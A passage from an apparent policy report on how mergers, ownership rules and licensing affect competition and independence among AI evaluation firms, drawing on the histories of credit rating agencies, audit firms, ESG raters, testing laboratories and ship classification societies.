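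Mergers can also increase innovation. A study across many industries found that they did, especially when the two firms used similar technologies. In the hard disk industry, some firms did more research and produced more new products after mergers reduced the number of manufacturers from five to three. Another study of the same industry estimated that an extra competitor greatly increases the incentive to innovate when there are only a few firms, but makes little difference when there are many. Its simulations supported blocking mergers once three or fewer firms remain. Haucap and Stiebale think authorities should often worry even when there are more than three.

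If frontier evaluation can support only two or three firms, it is in the range where losing one would matter most. The evidence is only a rough guide, though. Many of these studies count patents, which seem to matter much less to evaluators than to drug companies. Studies of firms after a merger also miss start-ups that entered the market years earlier in the hope of being bought. Cunningham and colleagues therefore leave open whether killer acquisitions harm society overall, even though they find that these purchases end useful projects.

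### When the buyer is an AI developer or sells to one

An AI developer might buy an evaluator for its staff and tests, but it could also want to avoid a report that delays one of its models, a motive another evaluator lacks. Suppose the developer sees a 5% chance that an evaluator's report will delay its next model, at a cost of $500 million. The expected loss is $25 million, several times what a small evaluator might be worth by itself. Buying the firm to avoid that loss would be pointless if the law then required the developer to use an equally capable outside evaluator, but much more useful if hardly anyone else could do the test.

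Innovation might benefit if an AI developer bought an evaluator. The evaluator would gain money, computing power and probably better access to models. Haucap and Stiebale find the evidence more favourable for vertical mergers, which join companies at different stages of the same business, than for mergers between competitors. But the public would lose an outside check on the developer. Other developers would probably stop using the evaluator too, because they would not want to show their secrets to a competitor's subsidiary. They would then have fewer evaluators to choose from, even though no evaluator had bought another.

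The new owner could also favour its own evaluator. When the chip maker Intel bought the security company McAfee, the European Commission feared that Intel would make competing security software work less well on its chips. Intel had to promise McAfee's competitors the technical information they needed. A developer that owned an evaluator might similarly give that evaluator earlier or deeper access to its models than outside evaluators got, and the outsiders' methods would fall behind.

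A buyer that sells other things to developers is a less obvious threat. Suppose a cloud computing company earns $100 million a year from a developer and buys an evaluator that earns $3 million a year from the same client. The sale raises the revenue that an unwelcome report puts at risk from $3 million a year to $103 million, although the number of evaluators is unchanged. A consulting firm with large contracts at AI companies would be in a similar position. An insurer that covered developers against accidents would have the opposite incentive.

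The hope of a sale can also affect an evaluator's judgement before anyone makes an offer. If a founder sees a 20% chance that a client will buy the firm for $50 million, annoying that client could cost the founder $10 million on average. That is as much as the bribe in the earlier example based on Strausz's model, but it can influence the founder without the client offering anything. A rule that stopped developers from buying evaluators would remove this temptation. It would also lower the price a founder could hope for, but probably not by much if insurers, inspection companies and other evaluators could still bid.

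## Buy-outs among certifiers and AI testing firms, and the rules that limit them

Rating agencies mostly merged with other rating agencies, and accounting firms with other accounting firms, which left their clients with fewer firms to choose from. The buyers of sustainability raters were mostly larger companies in related businesses, and the same has been true so far of AI testing firms. None of the main AI deals between 2024 and November 2026 joined two competing evaluators. Merger law focuses mainly on purchases of competitors, so if this pattern continues, limits on who may own an evaluator would probably matter more.

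### Four new rating agencies that didn't last

In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to rely on credit ratings from agencies it considered nationally recognised, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. SEC staff later approved four more, according to the commission's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003): Duff & Phelps in 1982, McCarthy Crisanti & Maffei in 1983, IBCA in 1990 and Thomson BankWatch in 1991.

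All four new agencies had disappeared by the end of 2000. Duff & Phelps absorbed McCarthy in 1991. Fitch merged with IBCA in 1997, then bought Duff & Phelps and BankWatch in 2000, as its chief executive told the US Senate (Joynt (2005), in *Statement of Stephen W. Joynt*). After 25 years, the SEC was back to the three agencies it had started with, which a count of new licences alone would not have shown.

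Fitch had no leading position to protect when it bought Duff & Phelps for $528 million. Joynt said Fitch wanted to become a worldwide alternative to Moody's and S&P in every kind of rating. American Banker's *Fitch/Duff Merger Increases Competition* reported that many in the market expected the merged firm to win business from the two leaders, though one analyst dismissed the deal as a union of also-rans. Fitch did grow, and Becker and Milbourn linked its growth to more generous and less accurate ratings from the older agencies. Other researchers doubt that this growth made the ratings more generous.

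Something similar happened in Canada, where S&P expanded in 2000 by buying the Canadian Bond Rating Service. This left the local agency DBRS with a much larger competitor. *Does competition affect ratings quality?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2019) found that DBRS's ratings became more favourable and less informative as competition from S&P increased. Both studies measure the effect of stronger competition, not the purchases themselves, so they can't show what the smaller agencies would have contributed if they had stayed independent.

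The American purchases did reduce variety. IBCA and BankWatch had won the SEC's approval for their expertise in rating banks, and no such specialist remained on its list after 2000. By 2005 the number of approved agencies was back up to five, with the addition of DBRS and the insurance specialist A.M. Best (SEC, *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization*, 2005). A 2006 law made approval easier, but purchases continued. In 2019 Morningstar, which already owned an approved agency, bought DBRS.

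### Eight accounting firms become four

Eight firms audited most large American companies in the 1980s. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the investigative office of the US Congress, explains how they became four:

- In 1989, Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells merged with Touche Ross. Six firms remained.
- In 1998, Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand, which left five.
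- In 2002, Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice in the Enron case.

Partners told GAO that their firms had merged mainly to keep up with clients who were expanding abroad. Ernst & Whinney, for example, had a Pacific Rim network that Arthur Young lacked. Partners also wanted to spread the cost of new computer systems and training over more work, and some didn't want their firm to become the smallest of the leading firms. Two AI evaluators could similarly merge to share costs.

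In 1997 the US Justice Department and the European Commission began reviewing two proposed mergers, one between Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand and the other between Ernst & Young and KPMG. Ernst & Young and KPMG withdrew their proposal, and the Price Waterhouse merger went ahead. Merger control could not prevent the later collapse of Andersen, whose partners and clients left within months. Only 13% of its former public clients moved to a firm outside the remaining four. If a licensing agency revoked the licence of one of three frontier evaluators, most of its clients would probably move to the other two.

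By 2003 the four remaining large audit firms audited 78% of American public companies, which accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales. Large companies often had fewer than four firms to choose from, because independence rules stop a firm from auditing a client to which it sells certain other services. A company that wanted to leave one of the four and bought such services from another had only two left. In a follow-up survey of large companies, GAO found that some worried about this.

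GAO found no evidence that the mergers had harmed competition. Adjusted for inflation, audit fees stayed flat or fell slightly from 1989 to the mid-1990s and rose only later. GAO also found no research linking the mergers to changes in audit quality or independence. Researchers had measured both in general but disagreed about the results. These findings are weak reassurance, because nobody had directly tested how the mergers affected quality or independence, and GAO warned that the past might be a poor guide after the loss of Andersen.

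The mergers may have indirectly weakened auditors' independence. Consulting grew from 11% of the large firms' revenue in 1975 to 45% in 1998, and some firms had merged partly to expand it. A firm that earns nearly half its revenue from consulting has more to lose by challenging a client's accounts. Three of the four remaining firms later sold consulting businesses.

GAO also asked whether smaller accounting firms could merge to create a fifth large one, much as Fitch had grown through mergers in credit rating. Its simulations suggested that the merged firm would still lack the resources to compete seriously for the largest clients. Grant Thornton, the fifth-largest firm, had American revenue of $400 million in 2002, an eighth of the revenue of KPMG, the fourth-largest. Letting small evaluators merge could therefore strengthen competition, but it may do very little if they are far behind the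 largest firms.

### Sustainability raters and their new owners

Sustainability raters score companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. Many began as small specialist firms, and most of the best known now belong to large financial groups. The index company MSCI bought RiskMetrics, which owned the raters KLD and Innovest, in 2010. Moody's bought a majority stake in Vigeo Eiris in 2019, and S&P bought the ratings business of RobecoSAM later that year. Morningstar took full ownership of Sustainalytics in 2020. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse bought most of the rater ISS in 2021, and the London Stock Exchange's owner acquired the ESG ratings of the data company Refinitiv.

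Many raters remained after these purchases. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) cites an estimate of 59 operating in the European Union, a few of them large and most of them small. Emma Avetisyan and Kai Hockerts interviewed 37 people at raters and rated companies, and found that small raters sold mainly because they struggled to cover their costs. Mirova's summary of their study, *The Consolidation of the ESG Rating Industry as an Enactment of Institutional Retrogression*, reports that the merged raters covered more countries and became more professional, but often made their methods less rigorous and lost some of the pioneers who had built the firms. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people who disliked a takeover may have remembered its drawbacks more readily than its benefits.

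The evidence on independence is firmer. Investors pay for most sustainability ratings, so Vigeo Eiris had fairly little reason to flatter the companies it scored. But companies pay for their own credit ratings, and many were clients of Moody's. Once Moody's owned Vigeo Eiris, a harsh sustainability score could annoy a Moody's customer.

*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) found that after Moody's and S&P bought ESG rating firms, those firms' scores rose for companies that already paid the new owner for credit ratings, relative to companies that did not. The increase was about 17% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between companies. For Moody's clients, it was 1.287 points, or about 4% of the average score, according to NTU's *Credit ratings clients of Moody's, S&P had better ESG scores*. The two samples each covered more than 4,000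 companies between 2016 and 2020.

Several details suggest that the commercial tie was the cause. The gain was larger for companies that did more business with the parent. It was smaller for those that disclosed more about their own record, perhaps because a flattering score would have been easier to spot. The new scores were also worse at predicting later ESG news, which is evidence against the possibility that credit analysts had made them more accurate by passing on private information. The favoured companies issued more green bonds, which finance environmental projects, and the parents kept more of these companies' credit rating business.

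A shared investor may cause bias even without a takeover. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) found that companies received higher scores from a rater when the same large institution owned part of both. Raters without that connection gave these companies lower scores, and companies with high initial scores often did worse later. An investment fund with large stakes in an AI developer and its evaluator could create the same problem.

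The new owners also changed the raters' methods. According to Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets*, after the 2010 purchase MSCI replaced the single set of indicators used for all industries with a different set for each, which raised or lowered companies' scores without any change in their conduct. The new method may well have been better, but clients who preferred the old one could no longer get it.

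Moody's gained less than it might have hoped from buying Vigeo Eiris, a much smaller firm and one of Europe's best-known sustainability raters. *From extraordinary to ordinary* analyses more than 24,000 of Moody's credit rating reports from 2012 to 2024. After the purchase, analysts used the vocabulary of sustainable finance more, but it had less influence on the ratings. In 2024, five years after the purchase, Moody's agreed to use MSCI's sustainability ratings and began to wind down its own, including Vigeo Eiris's.

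### Who has bought AI testing firms

Purchases of AI evaluators differ from purchases of companies that make monitoring software, though the two are easy to confuse. Monitoring software records what a company's AI systems do in use and flags their errors. The company using the software runs it and sees the results itself, so no outsider judges the systems. A sale of the software maker may raise prices or slow innovation, but the public doesn't lose an independent check on a developer.

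The table lists the main deals. Prices for the two CrowdStrike purchases come from press reports.

| Date | Buyer | Firm | What the firm did | Price | Work for outsiders afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Deloitte | Gryphon Scientific | Tested AI models for biological risks | Undisclosed | Continued |
| June 2025 | Meta | Scale AI (49% stake) | Labelled training data, ran benchmarks | $14.3 billion | Continued, but large clients left |
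| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Made red-teaming software | Undisclosed | OpenAI promised to keep the free version |
| August 2026 | Dynatrace | Arize | Made monitoring and evaluation software | $915 million | Software to continue |
| September 2026 | Beacon | Haize Labs | Red-teamed models, made testing software | Undisclosed | Unclear |
| October 2026 | Collibra | trail ML | Made compliance software | Undisclosed | Software to continue |
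| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler | Made monitoring software | $400 million | Software to continue |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Made automated attack tests | $95 million | Software to continue |

Gryphon and Haize are the clearest cases of evaluators that had worked for leading developers before they were bought. Gryphon, a small biosecurity consultancy, had tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI. This work continued after Deloitte bought the firm, and Anthropic's 2025 reports on its Claude models list Deloitte among the outside groups that helped with biological tests. But Deloitte also has other dealings with Anthropic. In October 2025 it agreed to give Claude to about 470,000 employees, and it helps clients adopt the system. Vigeo Eiris was in a similar position after Moody's bought it. Nobody has shown that Deloitte's other dealings with Anthropic affected its tests.

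Haize Labs had helped Anthropic and OpenAI test and safeguard their models before Beacon bought it, according to Scott (2026), in *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability*. Beacon owns 45 software companies that serve customers such as campgrounds and construction firms. Dina (2026), in *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'*, reports that Haize's staff became Beacon's research group and that Haize's chief executive now leads work on the AI system Beacon installs across those companies. Haize's testing for outside clients has therefore probably shrunk or stopped. Beacon had no competing evaluator to protect and wanted the engineers for other work, so this was not a killer acquisition in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, but the market for frontier evaluation may still have lost a supplier.

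Meta's investment in Scale AI shows how clients react when a competitor buys into a firm they use. Scale mainly prepared training data, but it also published benchmarks, and in February 2025 it announced that the US government's AI Safety Institute had chosen it as an outside evaluator. Four months later, Meta took a stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but now planned to cut ties. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, though it had begun doing so before the deal. Scale soon laid off about 14% of its staff. Its clients worried more about exposing secrets in their training data than about the honesty of its benchmarks, but an evaluator with access to unreleased models would hold equally sensitive material.

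Clients of Promptfoo can protect themselves more easily because anyone may copy its open-source code. A company that distrusts OpenAI could keep running the version it has, but it would have to maintain that version itself, and OpenAI now employs the people who know how to improve it.

In most of the other deals, the buyer is adding AI tools to a larger set of products. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) describes security companies' purchases of AI specialists as a theme of the year. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that both purchases should close in CrowdStrike's quarter ending in January 2027. CrowdStrike will sell Fiddler's monitoring as part of its security platform. Dreadnode comes closest to evaluation, since its software runs more than 100 known attacks on a model or agent and ranks the weaknesses it finds.

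Dynatrace is acquiring Arize, whose software measures how often a client's AI gives false or faulty answers. Arize's founders are moving to Dynatrace, and one of them will keep running the team, according to Whiting's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (2026). Stan's *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (2026) describes trail ML's software, which works out which rules apply to an AI system and checks whether the system's controls work. In a similar deal, Anaconda, which supplies tools to programmers, bought Enkrypt AI in August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

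Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon comes closest to one certifier buying another, because Deloitte audits companies' accounts and sells AI assurance. But the two did not compete in biological testing. Bova and colleagues worry about larger evaluators buying smaller ones, but few such purchases have happened so far, perhaps because few evaluators are large enough yet to buy others.

### What merger law can reach

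Competition authorities usually learn of a merger because the law requires the buyer to report it, but small deals are exempt. In the United States, the basic reporting threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million. Deals worth up to $535.5 million can also be exempt if one side is small enough. A service firm generally qualifies as small enough if it has less than $267.8 million in sales and less than $26.8 million in assets.

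Dreadnode's price falls below the basic threshold. Even Fiddler's $400 million sale might be exempt if the firm had few assets. Most evaluators are much smaller than either firm. METR's budget, for example, was $8.2 million in 2025. METR is a charity and has no shares to sell, but a company of its size could be bought without the authorities learning of it.

Deals that companies don't have to report to the authorities get very little scrutiny. The United States raised its reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million in 2001, and Thomas Wollmann compared deals before and after the change in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019). Investigations of the newly exempt deals almost stopped, and mergers between competitors became much more common among them than among deals that companies still had to report. American law lets the authorities challenge a merger of any size, even years later, but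 they have to find it first, and by then the buyer may have dismissed the acquired firm's staff and abandoned its tests.

Some countries, including Italy, Ireland, Denmark and Sweden, let officials call in a small deal, meaning that they can demand to review it even if the buyer did not have to report it. In 2024 Italy called in the chip maker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, and passed the case to the European Commission, which approved the deal. The Commission can't freely call in small deals itself. It tried to review the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which makes cancer tests, but the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that national authorities could not refer to it a deal that they had no power to review themselves.

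British companies don't have to report mergers, but the competition authority can investigate those that meet certain tests. One test, in force since January 2025, covers a buyer with at least a third of a British market and more than £350 million in British turnover, even if the firm it buys is not a competitor. It could apply to an AI developer that bought an evaluator. Under the same law, if neither firm's British turnover exceeds £10 million, the authority generally can't intervene on the ground that the merged firm would have a large share of the market. Britain's specialist AI assurance firms add an average of £4.3 million each to the economy, so many of them could probably merge freely.

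A large evaluator could also buy its rivals one at a time. If it pays $40 million each for five small firms over three years, it will spend $200 million and might remove most of its competition without having to report any of the deals in the United States. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, the authorities may examine such a series as a whole, but the buyer doesn't have to tell them about it.

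Australia has gone further by requiring buyers, since January 2026, to add up their purchases over the previous three years of firms offering the same or substitutable services. A buyer with at least A$500 million in Australian turnover must report a purchase once the purchased firms' combined Australian turnover reaches A$10 million. If each of the five evaluators earned A$3 million in Australia, the buyer would have to report the fourth purchase, which would bring the total to A$12 million. The authority could then block that purchase, but it could not normally act against the earlier three. A buyer with turnover below A$500 million would not have to report unless it crossed a higher threshold.

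Even these rules can miss deals that transfer staff and influence but not formal control. The American reporting rules cover purchases of voting shares, and Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes. TechCrunch reported that in August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, a maker of evaluation software, without buying the software. Humanloop closed its service, and its customers had to move elsewhere. A developer could hire away most of an evaluator's staff in the same way.

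### Limits on who may own a certifier

Governments have used ownership rules to protect certifiers' independence in several industries. The table gives some that apply in 2026.

| Industry | Rule | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rating, EU | An investor with 5% or more of one agency may not hold 5% or more of another | One agency may buy another outright, and diversified funds may hold shares in both |
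| Sustainability rating, EU | A rater may not provide credit ratings, audits or consulting within the same legal entity | One parent may own companies that do each |
| Auditing, EU | Auditors and audit firms must hold most of the votes in an audit firm | Outside investors may hold the rest |
| Auditing, US states | Licensed accountants must own most of an audit firm | Investors may buy the firm's other businesses |

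The 2013 European rule on credit rating agencies addresses the kind of influence that Tang and colleagues found, in which a shared owner may soften a rater's judgement or discourage two raters from competing. But it would not have prevented Fitch from buying Duff & Phelps, because it exempts agencies within the same group. The same rule for AI evaluators would stop a venture investor from holding a tenth of each of two evaluators but would let one of them buy the other.

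The European Union adopted its rule on sustainability raters partly because a study had found conflicts of interest among them, and the rule has applied since July 2026. Putting the businesses in separate legal entities should keep consultants out of rating decisions, but Vigeo Eiris was already a separate company inside Moody's when its scores for Moody's clients began to rise. A parent can influence a subsidiary by setting its budget and choosing its managers. If the bias arose that way, legal separation alone won't remove it.

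Rules for auditors are stricter because they limit control by outsiders, but they also make it harder for audit firms to grow. GAO found that smaller audit firms struggled to expand partly because their partners had to supply most of the capital. A similar rule for AI evaluators would have kept Beacon from buying Haize, but it would also discourage the venture capital that Hadfield and Clark expect to fund new methods. Governments would first have to decide who counts as a qualified evaluator, since AI evaluation has no licensed profession like accountancy.

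Private-equity funds, which buy companies to improve and resell them, get around the American rule by having an accounting firm split in two. Accountants keep the audit practice, and the fund invests in a second company that does the tax and consulting work. That company usually also supplies the audit practice with staff and offices. TowerBrook did this with EisnerAmper in 2021, and New Mountain Capital did it with Grant Thornton's American firm in 2024. The accountants still sign the audits, but they depend on a company whose owners want to sell it at a profit within a few years.

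Grant Thornton has used its investors' money to combine with sister firms abroad, and competition could benefit if it becomes a more serious rival to the four largest firms. But the investors have a reason to favour consulting over audits if consulting earns more. It is too early to say how such deals affect audit quality.

### Approving a new owner as a condition of the licence

A licensing agency could require its approval before anyone buys a large share of an evaluator. Financial regulators already have similar rules. FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that Hassabis has proposed as a model for AI, requires a firm to apply at least 30 days before a change that would give one owner 25% or more of the firm. In Britain, anyone who wants 10% or more of a bank or insurer needs approval first, and regulators normally have 60 working days to decide.

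Hadfield and Clark leave it to governments to write rules that promote competition between private regulators and protect their integrity. A licensing agency could serve both purposes by requiring its approval before an evaluator changes owners. This requirement would apply to a purchase of any size, and the agency could refuse a buyer that earned most of its income from AI developers, even if the buyer owned no other evaluator. To block a merger in the United States, a competition authority has to persuade a court that the merger would harm competition. A licensing agency could write its own test into the licence, such as a limit on how much an evaluator's owners may earn from the companies it examines.

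The agency could also approve a sale with conditions, such as requiring the buyer to complete existing evaluations, keep the evaluator's tests available to other licensed firms for two years, or report any contract between the parent and a developer. Such conditions would have been useful when Moody's bought Vigeo Eiris, because the conflict came from the parent's clients rather than the loss of a competitor.

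A developer that wanted influence without scrutiny could stay just below the percentage that triggers approval, or buy shares without votes, as Meta did. The agency would therefore need to count all shares and large loans, and perhaps any contract that supplied more than a certain part of the evaluator's income. Each addition would catch more attempts at influence but also make small evaluators spend more on lawyers.

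Blocking a sale would sometimes do harm. Many sustainability raters sold themselves because they couldn't earn enough, and blocking those sales wouldn't have made them profitable. If an evaluator is about to close, even a buyer with a possible conflict of interest may be better than none. Founders would also find it harder to raise money if investors thought officials might veto a later sale, so the agency should publish its criteria in advance and set a deadline for its decisions.

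An approval requirement also constrains a buyer only if the buyer wants the licence. Beacon wanted Haize's engineers to work on its own software, and it would have lost little by letting a licence lapse. The same is true of a developer that hires away an evaluator's staff.

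## Measures that make it easier to obtain a licence and start up

Rules about who may buy an evaluator are of little use if hardly anyone starts one. Governments have helped new certifiers in other industries by replacing informal approval with published criteria, opening up technical standards and relaxing rules for small firms. These measures brought more certifiers into credit rating and product testing, and some won a good deal of business. But the new rating firms did best in specialised or newer kinds of work, and most of the largest clients stayed with the firms they already used.

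### Registration of credit rating agencies

Before 2006, the SEC's informal approval of a rating agency depended mainly on whether investors already used the agency's ratings widely. This test was hard to pass because many investors wanted ratings only from agencies the SEC had approved.

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced this system with registration. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026) describes the registration process. The SEC has 90 days to approve an application or open proceedings to decide whether to refuse it. It must approve an agency that meets the legal requirements, has enough money and competent management, and has done nothing that would justify suspending it. For each class of rating, such as ratings of insurers, the agency needs written statements from at least two large investors who have used its ratings for three years. These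 conditions are clearer than a test of wide recognition, but they still exclude a firm that has just opened.

Five rating agencies had approval in 2005, and 11 were registered in June 2026, according to the SEC. The SEC's *Current NRSROs* gives registration dates for most of the additions: Japan Credit Rating Agency and Egan-Jones in 2007, LACE Financial in 2008, Mexico's HR Ratings in 2012 and Demotech, which rates insurers, in 2022. The newest is probably Pacific Credit Rating, a Latin American agency. Most of these firms had issued ratings for years before they registered. Kroll, the most successful newcomer, got its registration by buying LACE in 2010, so in this case the purchase of a small certifier increased competition.

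At the end of 2023, S&P, Moody's and Fitch still had 94.15% of all outstanding ratings, down from 98.8% in 2007 (SEC, 2025). Their share of the industry's revenue was 91.9%. Some of the remaining ratings came from DBRS and A.M. Best, which had approval before the law changed. The agencies that gained recognition afterwards had only about 2.4% of outstanding ratings.

Government bonds make up more than three-quarters of all ratings and hide large differences between the other categories.

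| What the agencies rate | Share of the three largest agencies | Largest other agency |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 98.9% | Kroll, 0.6% |
| Banks and other financial institutions | 88.7% | DBRS, 5.9% |
| Other companies | 86.4% | Egan-Jones, 6.7% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% | DBRS, 22.9% |
| Insurers | 58.6% | A.M. Best, 33.4% |

Asset-backed securities are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, such as mortgages or student debt. Part of DBRS's share of this category comes from the many ratings it moved there from the government category in 2023. But the smaller agencies have also won a large share of the business in some parts of this market. By value, Kroll rated 63% of the privately issued American bonds backed by commercial mortgages in 2023, more than either Moody's or S&P, and DBRS rated 88% of those backed by student loans.

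Moody's and S&P are even stronger in ordinary corporate bonds than the table suggests. Most of these bonds have more than one rating, so one agency can rate nearly all of them and still have less than half of the ratings. Sibthorpe, in *Finishing What Congress Started*, counted 5,588 American investment-grade bonds at the end of 2024. Moody's had rated 98.6% of them and S&P 94.3%. Sibthorpe works for DBRS, which wants a larger share of the market, but his figures come from a standard financial database.

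He attributes the difference to how easily issuers can switch agencies. A bank that packages loans can pick new agencies for each deal, but a company that issues ordinary bonds has to satisfy investment funds whose rules often name the leading agencies. Many bond indices also count only those agencies' ratings, and index funds buy what is in the index. The SEC also lists these private rules among the remaining barriers to entry. Registration could not remove these rules because they were not part of the licence.

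AI evaluators could face the same problem. A law might accept a certificate from any licensed evaluator, but a bank buying an AI system could still insist on one from METR or Accenture. Bank staff would have little reason to choose an unknown firm, since nobody would blame them for choosing a well-known one.

### Ending the reliance on two testing laboratories

American workplace rules once gave two product testing laboratories a similar advantage. From the early 1970s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) accepted electrical equipment approved by a nationally recognised laboratory "such as, but not limited to" Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual. Other laboratories could in theory qualify, but had to prove they were comparable. In Compliance's *Lenny and Goliath* describes how one of them, MET Laboratories, fought this rule. According to OSHA, some of its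 other rules required certification by UL or Factory Mutual outright, and rival laboratories complained that they were losing money as a result.

In 1988 OSHA created a programme under which any laboratory could apply for recognition. OSHA examines the applicant, publishes a preliminary finding, and then publishes its decision. MET applied in April 1988 and received recognition on 16 May 1989 (OSHA, 2002). ETL Testing Laboratories also received it that year. By 2019 there were 19 recognised laboratories, according to Intertek's *30-Year Anniversary of NRTL Recognition* (2019).

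OSHA recognises a laboratory only for the types of test it has shown it can do, and the laboratory can ask to add more later. An AI licensing agency could do the same. An evaluator that wanted to test only for cyberattack abilities would not have to prove that it understood biology or hire anyone who did. In the earlier example, such a specialist had fixed costs of $5 million a year, compared with $20 million for an evaluator that covered everything.

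Both of these early entrants now belong to large international testing companies, ETL to Intertek and MET to Eurofins. Neither buyer was one of the two laboratories that OSHA had originally named, so the sales didn't return the newcomers' business to the old leaders. A larger owner may even have made each laboratory a stronger competitor to UL.

Legal recognition was probably worth more to these laboratories than to the rating agencies. An employer satisfies OSHA by using equipment that any recognised laboratory has approved, whereas many bond investors still want a rating from a particular agency. But OSHA lists the laboratories without publishing their market shares, so it is unclear how much work UL lost. The number of laboratories also does not show whether the tests improved.

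### Opening technical standards to outsiders

Classification societies inspect ships and write technical rules for building them. A shipowner needs a society's certificate to get insurance and, in practice, to trade. In 2009, the ten leading societies belonged to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which developed common technical standards. The European Commission suspected that IACS was hindering competitors by keeping them out of the association and its working groups and by withholding the documents that explained its standards.

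IACS offered commitments to change these practices, set out in its *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, and the Commission made them binding in October 2009. They required IACS to set quality-based membership criteria, let non-members take part in its working groups, and give them full access to its technical resolutions and the background papers (European Sources Online). IACS paid no fine and admitted no illegal conduct, according to *EU regulators set to close antitrust case against IACS* (Foo, 2009). The EU's competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, said the decision "opens up the ship classification market" (Agence Europe, *Commission accepts IACS pledges on ship classification*).

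The Indian Register of Shipping joined IACS in 2010, the Croatian and Polish registers in 2011, and Turkey's Türk Loydu in 2023. All four had been classifying ships for decades. Meanwhile, two members merged and IACS removed the Russian register, so the total rose only from ten to twelve. Members still classify more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage. The commitments may have helped some established national societies join IACS, but they don't seem to have led to the creation of new societies.

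AI evaluators need access to one another's methods too, but they can't publish everything, since test questions lose much of their value once they are public. A licensing agency could require evaluators to share their methods with other licensees under a duty of secrecy. It would have to choose carefully which methods they must share, because an evaluator that has to hand over every new test has less reason to develop one. The IACS commitments covered the association's common standards and left each society free to keep its own research private.

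The case also matters if evaluators form an association of their own. If a government accepted membership of the AI Evaluator Forum as proof of competence, the existing members would decide who could compete with them, and the government would need rules like those the Commission imposed on IACS.

### Lighter rules for small firms

The EU's Regulation 2024/3005 brought sustainability raters under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) from July 2026. Large raters need full authorisation, while small ones can use a temporary regime for up to three years, in which they notify ESMA and follow a shorter list of rules. ESMA (2025) says it checks only whether the firm qualifies for the regime, not whether it complies with those rules. The small firm saves time and legal fees, but clients can learn little about its competence from its presence on ESMA's register.

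ESMA has also tried to avoid a gap in supply. It says large raters that were already in business can keep working while it considers their applications, provided they met the deadlines for notifying it and applying. It is too early to know how many small raters will survive the move to full authorisation. A size limit may discourage some of them from growing, since a rater that wins one more big client could lose its exemptions.

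In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, helps smaller firms through its Audit Firm Scalebox programme. FRC's *Audit Firm Scalebox* says that firms new to auditing "public interest entities" (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) struggle to meet its expectations and to understand how it regulates them. FRC staff give these firms individual feedback. Under a new part of the programme, firms that commit to improving their quality systems can receive fewer inspections and less formal supervision in 2026 and 2027, according to FRC's *Building Capacity for Smaller Firms launch explainer*.

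The FRC's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) shows that audit firms outside the four largest have grown quickly in one respect. The table gives their combined share of the work.

| Clients | Share of audits in 2020 | Share of audits in 2024 | Share of fees in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public interest entities | 22% | 40% | 9% |
| The 350 largest listed companies | 6% | 13% | 2% |

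Fees averaged about £1 million per audit, which implies that smaller firms earned roughly £225,000 for each audit and the four largest about £1.5 million. In 2024, 29 of the 350 largest listed companies changed their auditor, and all of them moved from one of the four largest firms to another. The smaller firms' growth came before the lighter inspections, so the FRC can't yet claim that lighter inspections work. Some of that growth may reflect the largest firms dropping small clients.

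These auditors grew by serving smaller clients. Evaluators of frontier AI would have no such clients, because each of the few leading developers is the equivalent of one of the 350 largest companies. Evaluators of AI applications have a better chance of growing this way, since they can start with a small business and work up to a bank.

### Grants and free test tools

Governments can also pay some of a new evaluator's costs. In September 2025 Britain announced an AI Assurance Innovation Fund of £11 million ($14.8 million), according to MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025). OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) explains that the money is for developing new ways to check AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute has also run a £5 million Challenge Fund for research, with grants of up to £200,000 per project, as DIGIT reported.

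These sums would cover much more of the costs of evaluating AI applications than of evaluating frontier models. The whole innovation fund would cover the fixed costs of one frontier evaluator, at $20 million a year, for about nine months, or those of nearly 15 application evaluators, at $1 million each, for a year. A £200,000 grant would pay for one employee for about seven months at AVERI's cost per head, which could finance a useful new test but not a new frontier evaluator.

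Most of the fund may go to a public laboratory rather than to evaluation firms. In January 2026 the government gave £10.5 million to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, for a Centre for AI Measurement. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls the centre a central pillar of the fund. If all of this money comes from the original £11 million, only £0.5 million is left for everyone else. This may still be a sensible use of the money, because a public laboratory can keep providing reference tests to whoever is in the market, whereas a grant to one start-up is lost if the firm closes or an AI developer buys it.

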